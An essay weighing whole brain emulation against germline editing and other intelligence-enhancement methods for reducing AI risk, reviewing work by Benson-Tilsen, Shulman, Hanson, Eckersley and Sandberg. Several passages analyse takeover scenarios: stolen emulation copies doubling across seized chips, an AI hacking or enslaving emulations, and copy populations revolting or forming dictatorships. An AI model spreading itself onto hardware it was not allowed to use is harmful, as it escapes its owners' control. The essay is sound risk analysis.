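The developers might not know that a trial was going badly for the emulation. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reviews the argument that researchers could create enormous suffering by accident and fail to recognise it. Some philosophers would ban attempts to build conscious machines for this reason. A human emulation could tell the developers that it was suffering, unless a fault had damaged its ability to express distress.

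Failed biological trials also hurt people, and neither an embryo nor an emulation that doesn't exist yet can consent. But patients and children have bodies that doctors know how to examine, and laws already protect them. Chomanski compares an emulation's dependence on its makers to that of a very small child, except that the emulation has an adult's mind and may never become independent. He thinks protecting emulations requires institutions rather than researchers' good intentions, and he expects competing organisations to do it better than a single central authority. This conflicts with the proposal to prevent reckless enhancement of emulations by putting the technology under a monopoly, because a mistreated test emulation would then have nowhere else to go.

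## What could not be undone

Every known way of scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain, so the first irreversible step comes before anyone can test the result. In a drug trial, by contrast, doctors can stop when patients become ill.

### The person

If the emulation fails, the volunteer is dead and the builders have only their images and samples. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists several possible causes of failure. The builders might have missed a molecule that matters, imaged one region too coarsely, or let uneven swelling corrupt part of the map. They could sometimes fix such errors by re-imaging brain sections stored on tape. But a microscope that shaves a block of tissue destroys each layer as it works, and no stored sample can show how a living synapse changed over a week.

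Even the images may not last. The raw images of one human brain would fill about 10²¹ bytes, by the memo's estimate. Even compressed a hundredfold, they would cost $2.4 billion a year to store at cloud prices, or perhaps $100 million to $500 million on the project's own machines. The finished wiring diagram would take only a few petabytes. A team short of money would be tempted to keep the diagram and delete the images, after which nobody could correct a tracing error.

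Gene edits in an adult brain are permanent too, because most neurons live as long as the person does. A second treatment might change some of the DNA back, but it would reach a different set of cells and do some damage. Transplanted neurons grow connections through the surrounding tissue, so a surgeon couldn't remove them. A signalling molecule would leave the body, but any learning or loss that happened while it was acting would remain.

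Surgeons can remove many implants, but they cannot undo the scarring or replace the neurons that the electrodes killed. Removal can also be a loss for the patient. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself, but had to have it removed when the company behind it ran out of money.

A germline change lasts for the child's whole life, and she can pass it on. If she carries one copy of an edited variant, each of her children has an even chance of inheriting it. With two children per family, the expected number of carriers stays at one in every generation, so the variant neither spreads nor reliably dies out. Her intelligence would fade faster among her descendants because it depends on many variants at once. If the genetic part of her advantage is *A* and her descendants all have children with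 average partners, their expected advantage after *n* generations is

*A* / 2^*n*

An advantage of seven SDs would become 3.5 in her children, 1.75 in her grandchildren and less than one in the generation after that.

A germline mistake is permanent for the child but fairly easy to correct in the next generation. If a parent has one copy of a harmful variant, about half of their embryos don't have it, and a clinic could select one of those, provided somebody has worked out which variant did the harm.

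Embryo selection chooses among variants the parents already carry, so it adds no new ones to the population, but editing can. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls to try to copy a natural variant that protects against HIV, but he produced different mutations in the same gene.

### What a backup can restore

Supporters of emulation can reply that once the scan has succeeded, emulation is the most reversible method for an individual mind. If an attempt to make the emulation more intelligent also makes it cruel, engineers can restore a backup made before the change. No doctor can return a patient's brain to the state it was in before a gene edit. Storing four petabytes of backups at $20 per terabyte per month costs about $1 million a year, compared with $350 million a year to run the emulation.

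This is a good reply as long as the emulation stays inside a secure laboratory. Even there, the earliest possible backup is the original scan, which lacks anything that wasn't measured. Somebody also has to notice that the emulation has changed.

Backups protect much less once the emulation interacts with the outside world. Suppose it advises a government for a month and then turns out to have been subtly altered. The laboratory can restore the version from before that month, but ministers have already acted on the advice.

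If someone steals a copy of an emulation, the laboratory can't stop it by restoring its own version. Deleting every known copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

Each extra backup also gives thieves another target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a site has a 5% chance of losing its copy in an accident and a 1% chance of a theft. If the sites are independent, going from one site to three lowers the chance of losing every copy in the same year from 5% to about 0.01%. But it raises the chance that somebody steals a copy within 30 years from 26% to 60%.

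The first emulations would be awkward to steal. A four-petabyte copy would fill more than 130 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, or take about five weeks to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. A thief would then need 20,000 chips to run it. If engineers shrank an emulation to fit on 20 chips, it would take up less than two terabytes and the same connection could carry it in about 20 minutes.

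### Eckersley and Sandberg on computer security

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether anything predictable about emulation could make it catastrophic, and what policies might make it safer. They concluded that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal.

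Processor time matters so much because an emulation can't exist without it. If owners can protect their machines, anyone who wants more copies has to buy or rent the hardware, so the population grows only as fast as people are willing to pay for it. But a copy could seize machines that owners can't protect and run more copies of itself on them.

A country that relied on emulated workers and officials could lose many of them in a single break-in, and the attacker could use the captured machines to run emulations of its own people. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first, which raises the risk of war. A thread on the Orion's Arm science-fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, mentions a scenario in the paper called "The Attacker Always Wins". One participant adds that a capable AI would probably find it easy to hack or enslave an emulation, which is a serious worry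 if AI arrives first.

Early hardware would limit this kind of theft, because each copy would need 20,000 chips working in step. A data centre's owner would notice the loss of that many and could cut the power. The world's 40 million AI chips could hold about 2,000 such copies, so a single stolen copy would have to double only 11 times to fill them all. If each emulation needed only 20 chips, 21 doublings would produce two million copies, and the first few could hide on a small company's servers.

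Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when the first emulation worked, and the larger initial population should make it harder for copies of a few people to dominate. But if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, emulations may arrive with little warning.

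They tentatively favoured developing emulation in the open, with published methods and free software. They thought openness would make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. One likely reason is that many groups could then build emulations at about the same time, so none would have a long lead. If serious insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who stole a scan would already have the software to run it. They pointed to some arguments that good security is achievable.

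Eckersley was less encouraging later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). He said that engineers could build computers that are encrypted at every level, but in practice nobody does because they are less convenient to work with. Cloud servers usually decrypted data to process it. He expected strong encryption to come first in simple programs such as messaging apps. An emulation spread across thousands of chips would be far more complex. Chip makers have since added features that shield data while a program is using it, but researchers keep finding ways around them.

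Benson-Tilsen's argument about partial results also counts against openness, because open code would give AI developers each partial model as soon as it worked. A reader could accept Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning about finished emulations and still oppose open research while emulations are still being developed.

### An economy of copies

Emulations could also change society permanently without anyone breaking the law. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, its owner can profit by making another. Owners would therefore keep adding copies until the wage fell to the cost of the hardware.

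At $40,000 an hour, early emulations would put nobody out of work. If the cost fell to $40 an hour, copies would undercut human professionals, and each fall in chip prices would push wages lower. Shulman notes that standard economic models predict very fast growth in such an economy, with wages for most jobs below what a human needs to live on.

In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman asked what would happen to copies that could no longer pay for their hardware. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, running in a Google data centre and all expert in the same programming language. A new language replaces theirs, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google is about to evict them all, which would kill them. They might fight, and other emulations that expected the same fate would have a reason to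 join them.

Shulman saw two possible outcomes. The emulations might seize the owners' wealth, in which case biological humans couldn't live safely on their investments. Or the owners might have methods of control strong enough to make whole families of copies accept death, but then one group could use the same methods to build an obedient population and take over the world.

Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies weren't totalitarian. He expected emulations to accept death in a similar way. He added that owners could make revolts less likely by training copies of the same person in different skills, so that they wouldn't all become obsolete together, or by promising each copy a retirement in which it would run slowly and cheaply. He didn't think these measures implied a world dictatorship,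 any more than repossessing cars does.

Hanson's history shows that people can endure such conditions, but it's weaker evidence that they would endure them peacefully. The Alices would think alike and know one another's plans, and some would run the computers that everyone else depended on.

Shulman's 2010 paper examines which copies would outcompete the others in this economy. An owner could save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. He thinks this could increase output several-fold for tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also test training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Copies that minded dying would resist both practices. Copies willing to die for their group would do more work per chip, and could outbid the others for hardware.

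Shulman doesn't think this would require a strange new psychology. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Owners could start with people who hold such views and use training to strengthen those views.

This kind of selection favours compliance within a group, but it could make the group ruthless towards outsiders. Shulman describes a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a group that deletes and replaces its members every day might accept it. A country that banned such groups could fall behind one that allowed them, so national laws might not last.

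In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that property rights and contracts would bring most of the same benefits. A copy could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay. He also pointed out that firms and teams share values much more than nations do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that adapted to different jobs would be hard to merge back into one mind, and a group that kept restoring the same saved state would learn slowly. These are good reasons to doubt that one group of copies would take over everything, but weaker reasons to think that the surviving copies would have lives that people today would want.

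The most permanent outcome would be a dictatorship staffed by copies of emulated people. Human dictators die, and their soldiers and police sometimes change sides. Shulman points out that a government could fill its army and police with copies of one loyal person and replace each copy with a fresh one before its opinions changed. It might also assign a copy to watch each resident. 80,000 Hours also warns that digital people who don't age could lock in a set of values for a very long time.

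Shulman adds that the same ability could enforce a good constitution or a treaty. Rival countries could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's laboratories, then regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so they couldn't take military secrets home.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future in which emulations dominate the economy and some biological humans live on investment income. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that this is too optimistic, because such clever emulations should find a way to take that income, and humans would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. A critic of Hanson at Econlib (2016) was willing to grant that emulations were possible, but found his reasoning about what would follow not very rigorous.

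The greatest concern raised in the Scientific American article is that emulations might not be conscious, in which case humanity would have given way to a busy civilisation in which nobody felt anything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes a related danger, which he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers". As Shulman summarises it, unrestrained competition among uploads could eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience.

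All these economic arguments assume that emulations are the cheapest workers available, which is unlikely if AGI comes first.

Enhanced humans can't multiply the way emulations can. Wealthy families might still gain a lasting advantage, and countries might compete to enhance their citizens. But a government that regretted the policy could forbid new cases, and the enhanced generation would age and die like any other. To reduce a population of emulations, the government would have to switch people off, or store them and decide whether ever to wake them.

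### Published methods

Nobody can withdraw any method of raising intelligence once it is public. A polygenic score is a small table of numbers that anyone can copy. If a signalling molecule turned out to be an ordinary chemical compound, chemists could make it from a published recipe, and people would probably evade a ban, as they do with other drugs.

Governments can still restrict what people do with the knowledge. He Jiankui edited the twins' genes with CRISPR, a tool that scientists had been publishing work on for six years, and a Chinese court still sent him to prison. Creating an edited child requires a clinic, skilled staff and a pregnancy, so someone who breaks the rules leaves witnesses. Brain implants also require surgeons and operating theatres.

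Published instructions for making an emulation would at first be hard to use in secret, because the user would need a brain, thousands of microscopes and a great many chips. Anyone with enough chips could run a published emulation, because the scanning and modelling would already be done, and more people would have enough chips as computers improved. The emulated person could never again be sure how many copies of them existed or what those copies were going through.

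Eckersley and Sandberg argue for openness, but if they are wrong about computer security, a project that has already published its code cannot take it back. This is a reason to start in secret, since a secret project can still publish later. Secrecy could also do irreversible harm, though, because a group that was alone in having emulations might use its lead to gain power that nobody could afterwards take away.

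## What each method could gain for its risk

A dangerous method can still be the better choice if it does enough good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI designed from scratch has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. Germline engineering might have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself and lower the risk from AI to 28%. Emulation might have a 5% chance of causing one and lower the risk from AI to 15%. The chance of surviving both the method and the AI is then

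germline engineering: 0.999 × 0.72 = 71.9%

emulation: 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.8%

Emulation gives a better chance of survival here than germline engineering, although it is fifty times as dangerous. If it lowered the risk from AI only to 25%, the chance of survival would be 71.3%, which is worse than with germline engineering. The choice therefore depends on how much each method could achieve, and on whether more intelligence would make AI safer at all.

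### What adult methods could add

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points, as an optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing. The figure is his judgement of how much gain would remain given that the edits miss some cells, some genes are no longer active, periods of easy learning have ended by adulthood, and the brain has already accumulated damage.

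It would leave an average patient far short of his goal of seven SDs, but patients could start above average. If intelligence follows a normal distribution, about 260,000 people alive are more than four SDs above the mean, and a gain of three more would take them past seven. But they already carry more of the useful variants than most people, so they may have less to gain.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for implants, transplants or signalling molecules. The best argument for wiring distant brain areas together is that white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. It uses a lot of energy, so evolution would probably not have expanded it unless fast communication helped people think. Benson-Tilsen guesses that artificial links could carry signals faster than nerve fibres, but says the comparison needs proper research. A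 link between two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, which makes it worth trying, though he isn't sure it would improve philosophical thinking much.

### Where the fifty IQ points come from

For germline engineering there is an actual calculation. Measure both the polygenic score and IQ in SDs from the average. If the correlation between them is *r*, the best straight-line prediction is

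expected IQ = *r* × score

and the score explains a share *r*² of the variation in IQ. An existing score explains slightly more than 12%, so *r* is √0.12, or about 0.35. A child whose genome is 10 SDs above average on the score should then be about 3.5 SDs above average in IQ, which is 52 points. Benson-Tilsen rounds *r* down to a third and gets 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

Parents could never find such a genome by choosing among embryos, because only about one in 10²³ would score that high by chance. The best of ten embryos typically scores only about 1.1 SDs above the couple's average, because siblings differ less than strangers do. By the same formula, that is about six IQ points. The fifty-point figure applies to the stronger methods, which would edit many variants or select repeatedly in the laboratory.

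A better score would raise the ceiling.

| Variation in IQ that the score explains | Correlation | Gain from 10 SDs of selection | Selection needed to gain 7 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.35 | 3.5 SDs | 20 SDs |
| 25% | 0.50 | 5 SDs | 14 SDs |
| 50% | 0.71 | 7.1 SDs | 10 SDs |
| 70% | 0.84 | 8.4 SDs | 8 SDs |

The last row is close to a limit, because no genetic score can explain more of the differences in IQ than genes do. Benson-Tilsen says that genes account for more than 70% of those differences. Twin studies of adults support figures of that size, but estimates made directly from DNA tend to be lower.

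The calculation could overstate the gain if the score predicts less well within families, because some of its predictive power would then come from advantages such as a well-off home, which engineering a genome doesn't supply. If three quarters of the predicted effect is genetic, the gain falls from 52 points to 39, and if half is, it falls to 26. Editing has the further problem that geneticists often know which stretch of DNA matters without knowing which letter in it does. Choosing a whole chromosome includes the right letter, but an editor who changes the wrong one gains nothing.

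The genetic effects may also stop adding up. Adding them works well for ordinary genomes, and large studies would detect a slight departure from that pattern. They would not detect a limit that begins at six SDs, because only about eight people alive should score that high. Results from maize breeding are encouraging. Breeders in Illinois selected for oil content for more than a century and raised it from about 5% to about 20%, far above that of any plant they started with. But they could discard weak lines in every generation, while a laboratory that jumped 10 SDs at once could not.

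Benson-Tilsen argues that gains of this size are possible despite Algernon's law, the idea that evolution would already have made any easy and harmless improvement. On this account, natural selection is too weak to remove all slightly harmful variants while new mutations keep arriving, and a laboratory can select much more strongly.

### Why emulation has no fixed ceiling

Germline engineering can raise intelligence only until the child carries every useful variant. The brain must also fit in a skull and run on the energy that blood can deliver. An emulation has none of these limits. Its owners can add memory, processors and simulated neurons, or replace a component with a design that no cell could build. They can also keep improving the same mind, whereas geneticists have to start again with a new child.

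Emulation's lack of a ceiling doesn't guarantee a gain, because nobody knows which changes would make an emulation more intelligent than its original. If Benson-Tilsen is right that seven SDs are all that people need, and if better scores can reach that level, the lack of a ceiling is no reason to prefer emulation. The remaining reasons would be that a project can copy an emulation and doesn't have to wait for it to grow up.

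### The case that emulations would be of little use

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that AI would make emulations almost pointless as workers. A current language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would need several hours and cost roughly a million times as much. The chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need a hundred or more chips each.

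He doubts that a compressed emulation would ever catch up. Evolution had to build the brain out of slow chemistry, and much of the brain does work unrelated to abstract thought. A network trained to imitate a person would inherit that inefficiency, while AI developers can choose whatever design works best.

The value of emulations must therefore come from something specifically human. The memo considers four possibilities:

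- An emulation is a particular person, with that person's expertise.
- It has human values from the start.
- Its abilities have known limits.
- People might accept its authority more readily than an AI's.

The author dismisses the last two because engineers can deliberately build limits into an AI, and living people with AI assistants could give an oversight body the same legitimacy. The first two could matter, but he thinks copies of trusted people would arrive too late and cost too much.

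Developers might instead study one emulation as an example of human values. That would need less computing, but one person may be unrepresentative, and scanning more people would kill each of them. Language models already contain a detailed picture of human morality, and researchers can interview living people. An emulation might add something by showing what a person would conclude after years of reflection, but long reflection is the hardest behaviour to copy accurately, speed up or check.

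The comparison with AI assumes that people can trust AI with the work. He expects AI to be easier to inspect than an emulated brain. But emulations also have to compete with living people. At the memo's prices, a committee of twenty emulations would cost $800,000 an hour, compared with $4,000 an hour for twenty senior professionals. Even someone who trusts no AI could justify using emulations only for a task that living people are too slow or too few to do.

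### The case that digital people would make AI safer

Supporters of emulation have suggested several ways digital people could reduce the risk from AI. AI developers could have them check a system's decisions much more often than biological people could. Digital people would share some of AI's advantages, such as speed and copying, which would narrow the gap in power between humanity and AI. They would also do some of the work that companies now want AI for, which might slow investment in it. And a society of digital people would have strong reasons to police its computers, because criminals could enslave a digital person on a private server. That policing would also make it harder for a dangerous AI to hide.

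The first three arguments require emulations that are cheap or numerous. If an hour of an emulation's work costs 40 to 200 times as much as a professional's, nobody will use emulations for routine checks, and companies will still want AI. The fourth requires fewer emulations, since even a few valuable digital people would justify better security. All four depend on emulations coming early enough to matter.

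Supporters also admit that a digital population could make the economy grow much faster. AI research might then receive more money even if its share of the total fell. Rapid social change could leave governments less able to deal with AI than they are now.

The case is much stronger for the cheap emulations of a later decade than for the first ones. It would be stronger still if governments had stopped AI development, because emulations would then face less competition from better and cheaper AI.

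### Whether cleverer people would reduce the risk from AI

Any method that works could speed up AI development, because some of the people it makes more intelligent will help build AI. Benson-Tilsen has written one essay on why enhancement would reduce the risk from AI and another on why it might increase that risk.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) argues that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. The article argues that building a safe AGI is the same kind of problem, made harder because the first failure kills everyone. Its builders therefore have to get it right by thinking, while people who want to build a dangerous AGI can learn from each attempt that falls short. More brainpower should therefore help the people working on safe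 AGI more.

He also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine that might cure them. More intelligent researchers might also see the danger sooner. And if most of the world's smartest people said nobody should build AGI, other researchers would find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

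The second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), collects the opposing reasons. Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't believe all of them, though some give him pause. The most serious is that enhancement speeds up work limited by a shortage of ideas, such as theoretical AI research, which is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. Regulation depends less on ideas than on patient explanation, negotiation, and time for people to take in bad news. Most of the politicians and voters involved would already be adults and would get little enhancement.

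AI safety research may also use extra talent less efficiently than AI development does. Developers can try many ideas in parallel, quickly see which ones work, and combine them. Safety researchers often make progress by discovering that a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand those results first. He therefore thinks safety benefits most from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from many who are somewhat more intelligent. If so, a method that has a modest effect but is used by everyone could do more harm than a powerful one.

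Byrnes objects that enhanced people would do better research on both safety and capability. Suppose that at today's pace a safe AI needs 30 more years of research and a dangerous one needs 20. If enhanced people double the speed of both, the figures become 15 and 10, and the dangerous AI still comes first. The safe AI comes first only if enhancement speeds up safety research more than one and a half times as much as capability research. A treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate would be ready five years before the dangerous AI at today's pace, but if it still took 15 years when research was twice as fast, it would be five years too late.

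Benson-Tilsen uses the reversal test to argue that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one. The strongest answer is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction could disrupt them.

A reader of the second essay argued that intelligence does little for strategic judgement, because hardly any of the people alive today with an IQ above 145 work on the risk from AI, even now that the subject is well known. The reader first estimated that there are about 11 million such people, then revised this to figures between about 1 million and 7.5 million after another commenter objected. The reader concluded that enhancement could create harder strategic problems without making anyone better at solving them. Benson-Tilsen replied that he still expected enhancement to be very valuable. He added that this makes it more important to improve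 other traits too, and to give enhanced children a healthy intellectual culture to grow up in.

He compares this danger to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be tolerable if the child also gained an adult's self-control and disastrous otherwise. Geneticists would raise IQ first because it is what they can measure, and wisdom may not increase with it.

The evidence about what able people do now favours the pessimists. Benson-Tilsen's hope requires people several standard deviations above anyone in today's laboratories to choose differently, and nobody can observe such people yet. Byrnes also notes that such people would still need years of thinking and experimental data, so today's safety research would remain useful to them.

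He assumes in that essay that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. A project that makes emulations could choose to scan only people who oppose building AGI. That is an advantage over a technology sold in clinics, as long as the project chooses well and keeps control of the copies.

### Millidge's comparison with AI alignment

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that alignment, which means making sure that a powerful mind wants what other people would wish it to want, is harder for biologically enhanced people than for AI. Developers can inspect an AI, test thousands of copies and retrain it if it behaves badly. Nobody can do that to an enhanced person, and it would be deeply wrong to try. An enhanced person also has ambitions and self-interest from the start. History gives little reason to expect people with a large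 advantage over everyone else to treat the rest well.

Benson-Tilsen's reply to a related point from Byrnes is an argument against this. Benson-Tilsen argues that each generation already hands the world to the next without proof that its children will be good, and that this is reasonable because the children are human. A mind designed from scratch is a different problem, because it has no human values unless somebody succeeds in putting them there.

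They may both be right, because developers have better tools for correcting an AI, while an enhanced child starts much closer to the target. The tools matter more as the enhancement grows, because a person seven standard deviations above the mean is further from anyone whose behaviour is familiar. A modified emulation starts as a human, like the child, and engineers can copy and examine it, as they can an AI. But they can also make it less human than any enhanced child could be.

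### When a crash emulation programme could make sense

Benson-Tilsen argues against emulation research in his essay but allows for exceptions. One is a race against an AI company that has already found the brain's dangerous algorithms. The research might also be worthwhile if a copy of the brain's electrical activity alone turned out to be both easy to make and useful, or if AI developers found partial emulations harder to exploit than he expects.

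One reader of that essay proposed banning AI research first and then funding emulation research. Progress would be easier to judge than in AI safety, because ordinary scientists can test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse. Benson-Tilsen answered that emulation research is AGI research. A ban can restrict large data centres but will struggle to restrict theory, and an emulation programme would produce theory that could undermine the ban. The proposal therefore needs a ban that can hold while emulation research continues.

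The memo's author has a different objection to a crash programme before AGI, which is that money would buy very little.

| Investment before AGI | Time saved in building an emulation after AGI | Reduction in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 in a million |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 3 in a million |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 5 in a million |

Raising spending from $10 million to $1 billion would little more than triple the benefit. The field is too small to spend a billion dollars quickly, because it would first have to train people and build laboratories. If AGI is less than five years away, he expects the money to have essentially no useful effect. He thinks $10 million might be worth spending, but a $1 billion crash programme clearly would not be.

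Even in his best case for emulation, a worldwide halt after AGI, a rushed programme would need around $10 billion of equipment for the final scan. It would also need AI that is good enough to solve the remaining neuroscience and safe enough for people to let it try. Governments would have to worry enough about the next generation of AI to keep the halt in place for a year or more, and emulated people would have to offer some protection that living people using the same AI could not.
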